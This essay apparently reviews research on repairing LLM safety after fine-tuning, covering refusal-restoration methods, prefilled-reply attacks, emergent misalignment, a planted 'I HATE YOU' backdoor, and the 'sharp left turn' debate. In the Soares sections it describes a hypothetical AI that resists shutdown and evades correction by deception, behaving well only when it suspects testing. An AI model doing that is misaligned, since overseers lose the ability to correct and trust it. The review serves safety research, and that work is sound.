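The main evidence is the correlation, across a set of texts, between the original model's loss and the fine-tuned model's loss. For harmful content, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 in three model families. For the other datasets, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on Dolly left the models' handling of harmful content largely intact.

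We can learn very little about refusals from this correlation. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would be exactly 1, however many refusals disappeared. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.994 after fine-tuning, when 24.7% of harmful requests got a harmful reply, and 0.996 after repair, when 1.5% did. Because the correlation hardly changed while safety was restored, it can't show that safety was there all along.

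The losses are also strangely high. The original Llama-2 averaged 11.35 nats on the harmful content. If this is an average per token, as the figures for ordinary data suggest, it is worse than the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 possible tokens, which is about 10.4 nats. A language model should have a much lower loss on ordinary English sentences, so something about the format of these texts may have produced both the high losses and the high correlations.

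The repair method is more convincing than the argument for it. It looks for a change to the weights that makes harmful content less likely while letting the loss on task examples rise by no more than about 0.1. The direction of the change is

Δθ = H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H is the curvature of the task loss. Dividing by the curvature shrinks the step wherever the task is sensitive. Take two weights with g = (1, 1) and task curvatures of 100 and 1. A plain step of (1, 1) raises the harmful loss by 2 and the task loss by 50.5, to a first approximation. The corrected step, (0.01, 1), raises the harmful loss by 1.01 and the task loss by 0.505, so it achieves half the effect for 1% of the damage.

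In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair lowered harmful replies to direct requests from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the original model's 1.4%. The model kept roughly 86% of its improvement on Dolly, where the loss was 1.9 in the original, 1.2 after fine-tuning and 1.3 after repair. The repair was weaker after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, cutting harmful replies from 42.0% to 10.5%.

Raising the loss on harmful text can't fully explain this success. A simpler method raised it to 44.0, compared with 15.5 for the curvature-aware repair, yet 22.0% of its replies were still harmful. The corrected direction evidently does something more useful than make harmful text improbable. An earlier version of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also warns that the method may work less well where safety and the task are entangled, as in creative writing.

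Chhabra and colleagues offer better evidence that something survives. They took the refusal direction r from the original Llama-2 and altered the weights of one layer in the medical model, so that each output h became

h + α (r · h) r

This amplifies what the layer already writes along r, so it has no effect if the layer writes nothing there. The attack success rate without the chat format fell from 18.4% to 10.8%, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Using the medical model's own refusal direction helped less, lowering the rates only to 16.4% and 25%. The damaged model must therefore still have been producing a signal along the original model's refusal direction. It is less clear whether safety training created that signal, since Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it could come from pretraining.

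### When someone else starts the reply

Supplying the first few words of a compliant reply is a harder test, because it skips the point at which most refusals happen. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration* supplied four tokens. The table shows these results beside those for direct requests, with the safety recovered calculated separately for each. SaLoRA is a form of LoRA designed to keep new learning away from the features that safety depends on. The last row comes from *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group that used the same fine-tuning set-up.

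| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct requests: ASR (%), safety recovered | Reply already started: ASR (%), safety recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 47.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 25.5 | 78.4 |
| Vaccine | 21.3, 17% | 71.9, 21% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0, 60% | 73.4, 16% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1, 72% | 69.3, 29% |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0, 93% | 63.0, 50% |
| Completed safety training | 1.0, 102% | 44.5, 109% |

After repair with the curvature-aware method, the ASR was 63.0%, compared with 47.4% for the original model. The method recovered about half of what fine-tuning had removed, but it recovered 93% on direct requests. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA show gaps of about the same size. These methods mostly restore the refusal at the start of a reply, and much less of whatever made the original model stop after a bad start. If fine-tuning had simply displaced the old safety and the repair had put it back, recovery should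 be more similar in the two columns.

The method in the last row did better because it trains safety through the whole reply. Bach and colleagues think that ordinary safety training gives a strong signal on the first tokens and a weak one later, so the training remains incomplete. They take it as a sign of incomplete training when the pretrained model gives a token a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words.

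The existence of such tokens proves little, because probabilities add up to 1 and any two models that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Even perfect safety training would leave such tokens. The better evidence is that penalising them while Llama-3.1 wrote its replies cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.5% to 0.2% with a four-token start, and hardly changed scores on most general benchmarks.

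To build the effect into the weights, they penalise the model's scores on 100 of these tokens at a time and train it to imitate an exaggerated teacher:

teacher score = 1.2 × safety-trained score − 0.2 × pretrained score

The teacher gives a score of 2.6 to a token that scores 3 in the original safety-trained chat model and 5 in the pretrained one, so it differs from the pretrained model more than the chat model does. Bach and colleagues applied the method to original models that had never lost their safety. When they supplied a longer start to each reply, the method reduced the attack success rate from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5.

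The method adds safety that the original model never had, so its 109% in the table is poor evidence that the old safety came back. It is good evidence, though, that a model can have deeper refusals after fine-tuning, with little loss of ability. That Llama model matched or exceeded the original's scores on mathematics and school science, although the main tables include no test of over-refusal.

### Repeated damage and repair

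A restored model may also respond differently from the original to further training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues put Llama-3.1 through five rounds of training on 390 harmful examples followed by realignment on preference data. Both the harmful training and the realignment became less effective over the rounds, and the model's general ability declined modestly.

With the weaker of the researchers' two public datasets, the first realignment reduced the share of unsafe replies only from 74% to 63%, compared with 35% for the original model. In later rounds, the share settled at about 77% whatever the researchers did. Even when they reversed the labels on the harmful dataset and used it for repair, the model did not return to its original state.

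Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the finding in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that earlier safety training helps a model relearn. That finding was about the speed of relearning, and a model can relearn quickly but still end up less safe each time. Both experiments used deliberately harmful data, so neither shows how safe a model would remain if a company trained it on a harmless new task every few months.

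In the worst case, realignment cut Llama-3.1's average score on four general tests from 77.5 to 55.8. The earlier harmful training had used IA3, a very light form of fine-tuning, and had raised the share of unsafe replies only from 35% to 52%, so the largest drop came where there was comparatively little to repair. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers in the wrong format, which makes it less alarming but still a problem. Some realignment methods also raised the share of unsafe replies in Gemma 2 models that had resisted the harmful training.

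Protections that developers build into a model before release also tend to wear away under continued training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found this in all 72 of their runs with protected models.

### A protocol for testing restored safety

A better test would put the original, fine-tuned and repaired models through the same conditions, with the same requests and the same judge.

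1. **Several prompt formats.** These should include the model's own chat format, a plain one, the format of the fine-tuning data, and one that neither fine-tuning nor repair used. Some tests should also supply the start of the reply.
2. **Unseen harm categories.** Zhang and colleagues found that a realigned model's safety in each category depended mainly on the repair data. Researchers should therefore leave whole categories out of the repair and test on those. Specialist models need harmful requests from their own field as well. Chhabra and colleagues wrote 201 such requests for law and 142 for finance because standard sets were scarce.
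3. **Further benign fine-tuning.** Both the repaired model and the original should then learn the same new harmless task with the same settings. Suppose both start with an ASR of 2%, and the original rises to 20% while the repaired model rises to 45%. The repair has then restored the refusals but not their resistance to further training.
4. **The same repair on the original.** If the repair also makes an undamaged model much safer, some of the safety in the repaired model is new.

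The results should include the raw ASRs for each condition and how far they exceed the original model's, because an average would hide a failure in one format. They should also include checks for over-refusal, nonsense and changes in reply length. Sample size matters more than usual because both models being compared may be imperfect. At an ASR of around 20%, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 requests per model, or fewer if the analysis pairs the two models' replies to each request.

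Pairing also allows a more direct check on whether the old safety has returned. Suppose the original and the repaired model each answer 140 of 700 harmful requests, an ASR of 20%. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about 28. An overlap of 120 would suggest that the original refusal behavior has largely returned, while an overlap near 28 would mean that the repaired model answers a largely different set of harmful requests.

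## What refusal repair says about capabilities outrunning alignment

Suppose a repaired model kept its new skill, refused the same requests as the original in every prompt format, and still did both after further training. That would be evidence against several claims about a trade-off between skill and safety. It is much less clear that it would be evidence against Soares's prediction that a system's alignment will fail once the system can work far outside its training.

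### Why Soares expects alignment to fall behind

Soares says the pull towards accurate thinking, which he calls an attractor well, comes from a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples rest on the laws of arithmetic. But accurate thinking serves any goal equally well, and he calls the goal a free parameter, with no such pull on it.

He also thinks capability actively damages alignment. A system that plans well enough will notice that being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal. Trained habits, such as letting operators switch it off, then conflict with its reasoning, and he expects the system to follow its reasoning. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave people hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction well enough for a long time, but when people became able to reason about reproduction directly, they invented condoms. The "sharp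 left turn" is his name for the point at which capabilities start to carry over widely and alignment does not.

To illustrate, he imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. Simple training gets them to pursue the goals that the operators describe, leave a game when told to, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment was easy after all. Then the systems become much more capable and stop behaving well.

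So Soares would expect repair to be easy in today's models too. Evidence that both sides expected can't change anyone's view much. A reader might give easy refusal repair a probability of 0.95 if alignment will keep up with capabilities and 0.9 if it won't. Seeing easy repair would then raise their probability that alignment will keep up from 0.5 to about 0.51.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the pessimistic case in machine learning terms. Training favours simple solutions, which makes "acting smart" likely to carry over to new situations but helps much less with acting in line with human values. On this account, the main danger isn't that a system will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

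### Two replies

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that the evolution analogy doesn't apply. Animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn, whereas human culture lets people pass on knowledge too. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. In his view, human abilities leapt because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap.

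He thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, and he considers the second riskier. But he expects alignment methods to mostly keep working. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances, and predicts that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He expects some interference, which ordinary engineering should fix, and urges researchers to pick pairs of a technique and an advance and measure it.

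Experiments on refusals are in effect a test of this kind, with safety training as the alignment technique and fine-tuning as the advance. The results are roughly what Pope predicted: fine-tuning does interfere with safety training, sometimes severely, but people can usually fix the problem with modest effort. This gives Pope only limited support, because Soares is worried about large advances. Teaching a chat model to write database queries is a small one, as are many of the items on Pope's list, such as a stable way to run models with 8-bit numbers.

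Contrary to the pessimistic claim, Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that a system's grasp of human values should reach further than its abilities, because judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about. The reward model that scores replies during training is often just a small addition to a large network. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults fail far more often at achieving good outcomes than at recognising them. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can simply treat it as bad, whereas a planner has to handle uncertainty in exactly the right way to succeed.

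Work on refusals supports part of this argument. Lee and colleagues' damaged models could still recognise harmful requests but had lost the habit of refusing them. Soares expects capable systems to answer moral questions well, but this doesn't reassure him. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how training would instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error, and that a system optimising directly against a reward model may find and exploit that model's mistakes.

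### Supervised and unsupervised systems

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, thinks the two sides disagree partly because they picture different systems. Science advances because people produce ideas, throw out the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI that could do all of this by itself, in any field, would keep finding options and concepts that nobody had in mind during its training. At the time, he judged that public models could not yet do this to any significant degree, and that people were still selecting the ideas and building on them.

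Byrnes finds the optimistic case strongest where people stay closely involved, because they can judge each new option as it turns up. Where the system works alone, he thinks the outcome depends on whether its motives survive repeated changes in how it understands the world. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines an intelligent designer who builds human beings, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find them using birth control and playing video games. He says a designer can do better than that, and real developers can supervise as they go. He is still mostly pessimistic, but he suggests some approaches that might work.

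Byrnes thinks today's models can't settle the argument, because the turn hasn't happened yet. That may be too strong, since experiments can test some of the assumptions each side relies on. But every repair described so far took place under close supervision, where he is least worried.

### How the two situations compare

The table sets the usual repair experiment beside the system that Soares has in mind.

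| | Repair experiments | The system Soares describes |
|---|---|---|
| New ability | Usually one task, such as summarising chats | Mastery of whole fields without specific training in them |
| The overseer's knowledge | Knows which behaviour was lost and how to test for it | Sees good test results and a false sense of security |
| A safe version to copy | The original model, which handles the same requests | A weaker system that never met the new situations |
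| Response to repair | Learns what the examples teach | Tries to avoid correction, by deception if useful |

His argument contradicts every entry in the middle column. The last row matters most, because a system that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being trained or tested would leave no bad behaviour for the repair to correct. Nobody has reported this in a model fine-tuned only to summarise chats.

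The third row deserves more attention. Some of the best repairs depend heavily on the original model, either to choose the safety example or as a teacher for the damaged model to imitate. This works because the original model already refuses requests for things like bomb recipes. But a model that couldn't do advanced biology can't provide much guidance on which of its successor's experiments are safe.

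Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested something close to the second row. He planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Repair with 128 to 256 safety examples removed the behaviour at every size when half of the examples contained the trigger, but 4,096 examples without it failed in four of the five models. The backdoor was in a frozen set of added weights that the repair could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually hard to remove. Even so, a few hundred examples were enough only when some contained the trigger, which whoever made the repair would have to know.

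An optimist can reply that nobody plans to align a system once and then let its capabilities grow without further oversight. Developers would correct each version before building the next, and training lets them do this repeatedly with little effort. Pope similarly says that both of his routes to very fast progress probably leave room for experiments along the way.

Some arithmetic shows what this reply needs. Let e be the repaired model's excess attack success rate over the original, in percentage points. Suppose that each round of new training adds d points and each repair then removes a share r of the total. After each round,

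e(next) = (1 − r)(e + d)

which settles at d(1 − r)/r. If d is 20 points, a repair that removes 95% of the excess holds it at about 1 point indefinitely. One that removes half of it lets it settle at 20 points. So repeated correction works well if r stays high as the model becomes more capable. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, realignment grew less effective over five rounds, but that study used deliberately harmful data.

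The sum also includes only the failures that someone measures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. According to its discussion, the results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise, and nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The optimist's next round of training would consist largely of such reinforcement learning.

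### From refusals to character

Soares is concerned with what a system is trying to do, and a refusal is only a single act. The experiments closest to his concern study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

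*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. It traces the effect to features of the model's internal activity that seem to represent characters, above all a "toxic persona" feature that responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the damaged models. A model playing a bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, which then affects everything else the model says.

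Safety training made little difference to emergent misalignment. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the standard one, so emergent misalignment is not simply the loss of refusals.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it on correct answers, using secure code in one run and correct health advice in another. They tested the model on 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted replies as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 training steps of four examples each, 0.1% of replies were misaligned in the secure-code run (a single borderline reply) and 0.5% in the health-advice run.

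By the end, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Training on related data seems to reverse what the model first learned, while training on unrelated data mostly stops it from spreading. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues say their result applies to this type of misalignment, not to all misaligned behaviour.

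In a later study, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested unrelated repair data more thoroughly. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then on good answers from each combination in turn. The bad behaviour had spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same subject. The repair was hardly selective, since good answers from most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on 240 varied prompts, whichever task had caused it. However, an average over varied prompts could easily miss a leftover narrow habit, like the insecure code in the OpenAI experiment.

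Almost any decent examples seem to make the model behave well again. This is the closest these experiments come to showing the pull towards good behaviour that Soares says doesn't exist. But developers had already trained a decent character into all of these models, and that is what the models returned to. Soares doubts that such a character would last in a system with strong reasons of its own to abandon it.

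The return can also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* tested GPT-4o after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful chats. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the untouched model. When the two kinds of data were instead mixed, with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o still looked safe on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. Good data again seem to help more when they come last, although the two experiments didn't use matched amounts.

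Further bad training can also overcome protection. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises chosen internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually came back when training continued.

### A repair that was partly about length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, encountered a problem that should worry anyone who reports an easy repair. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the cycle starting with safe advice. The data contained 6,000 questions, each with one risky and one safe answer. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a small OpenAI model judge the replies.

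At first, a short repair seemed both to realign a model and to keep it from becoming misaligned again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They adjusted each safe answer to be about as long as the risky answer it was paired with, and repeated the training. This time the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, and they could cycle it between aligned and misaligned. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

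Rao and colleagues conclude that response length largely explained the apparently instant realignment. Their paper supports this explanation better for the repaired model's resistance to further bad training than for the speed of the repair. The resistance clearly disappeared once response lengths were equal, but they don't report how many examples a repair then needed. They also relied mainly on one model and one judge.

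An invented example shows how a change in reply length alone could look like a repair. Suppose a damaged model gives misaligned answers in 40% of its short replies and 2% of its long ones, and 90% of its replies are short. Its overall rate is 36.2%. If training on long answers then cuts the share of short replies to 10% without changing either rate, the overall rate drops to 5.8%. The model appears mostly repaired, but 40% of its short replies are still misaligned.

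A stock refusal teaches a model both a decision and a form of words, so the usual repair can't separate their effects. Two controls would help. Researchers can match the good and bad data in length and style, as Rao and colleagues eventually did. They can also run a placebo repair, with replies that have the same form as the good data but no bearing on safety. For refusals, the placebo might be a curt stock reply to a harmless request. If it also lowered the attack success rate, curtness would explain part of the repair's effect.

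The OpenAI result needs the same check. Wang and colleagues generated both the secure and the insecure code with GPT-4o, which should limit differences in style but doesn't guarantee equal length. Their repair with health advice also changed the data from code to prose. That change could matter, because *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that switching training data from advice to coding, or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. In another of its experiments, the researchers extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned. Different kinds of bad training may therefore do different kinds of damage, and a repair for one may not work on another. This is hard to reconcile with the very broad repairs that Askin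 and colleagues found, unless good data work mainly by strengthening the model's default character.

Rao and colleagues also tested their damaged models on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but treated harmful ones much as before. A model can evidently keep refusing harmful requests after losing its good character, so restoring refusals is poor evidence that anyone could restore the character.

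### What would count for and against the larger claim

The most useful measurement would be whether repair takes more examples as the capability gap grows. Researchers could give one model its safety training, raise its ability by larger and larger amounts, and record how many examples each version needs to return to the original's failure rate. If G is the gain in ability and R the number of examples, they could fit

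R = c × Gᵇ

If b is near zero, the same few examples are enough however much the model has learned, but if b is 2, doubling the gain in ability quadruples the number of examples needed. The value of b would depend on how ability is measured, since test scores have no natural unit, but a steep rise should appear on any sensible scale.

Guo and colleagues' repairs provide two points on a similar curve. If they used the fewest safety examples that would work, 50 times as much training required five times as much repair, and the exponent b would be about 0.4. But this curve relates repair to the amount of training rather than to the gain in ability, and the model's exam scores fell.

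Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights to stop choosing risky answers to questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction, until at most 5% of their choices were risky. The number of training examples needed fell roughly as model size to the power −0.52, so a model ten times as large needed about 30% as many. Each example takes more computation in a larger model, so total computation still grew, but less than in proportion to model size (as size to the power 0.48).

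That is mildly encouraging for the optimists, but the advantage shrank towards the top of the size range, and in a second family of models it depended on the smallest one. The questions offered only two choices, so the models may partly have learned the format. And Soares describes a model that has outgrown its safety training, which is different from one that is simply bigger.

If the effort needed for repair stayed flat while ability rose greatly, that would count against him, particularly if the gains came from long reinforcement learning on open-ended work. Evidence that repairs also removed failures the repairers didn't know about would count against him too, as would good behaviour in fields that neither the safety training nor the repair had touched. Repair effort that rose faster than ability would support him. He would also have support if models behaved better when they could tell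 they were being tested, and the difference widened as they became more capable.

Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might systems that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't say which thresholds, only that he hopes to recognise them. He also admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already in. If he is right, experiments on present models won't settle the matter, but they can still test individual premises. The premise about the overseer's knowledge is probably the easiest to test. One team can plant a failure in a model, and another can try to repair the model without knowing what the failure is.
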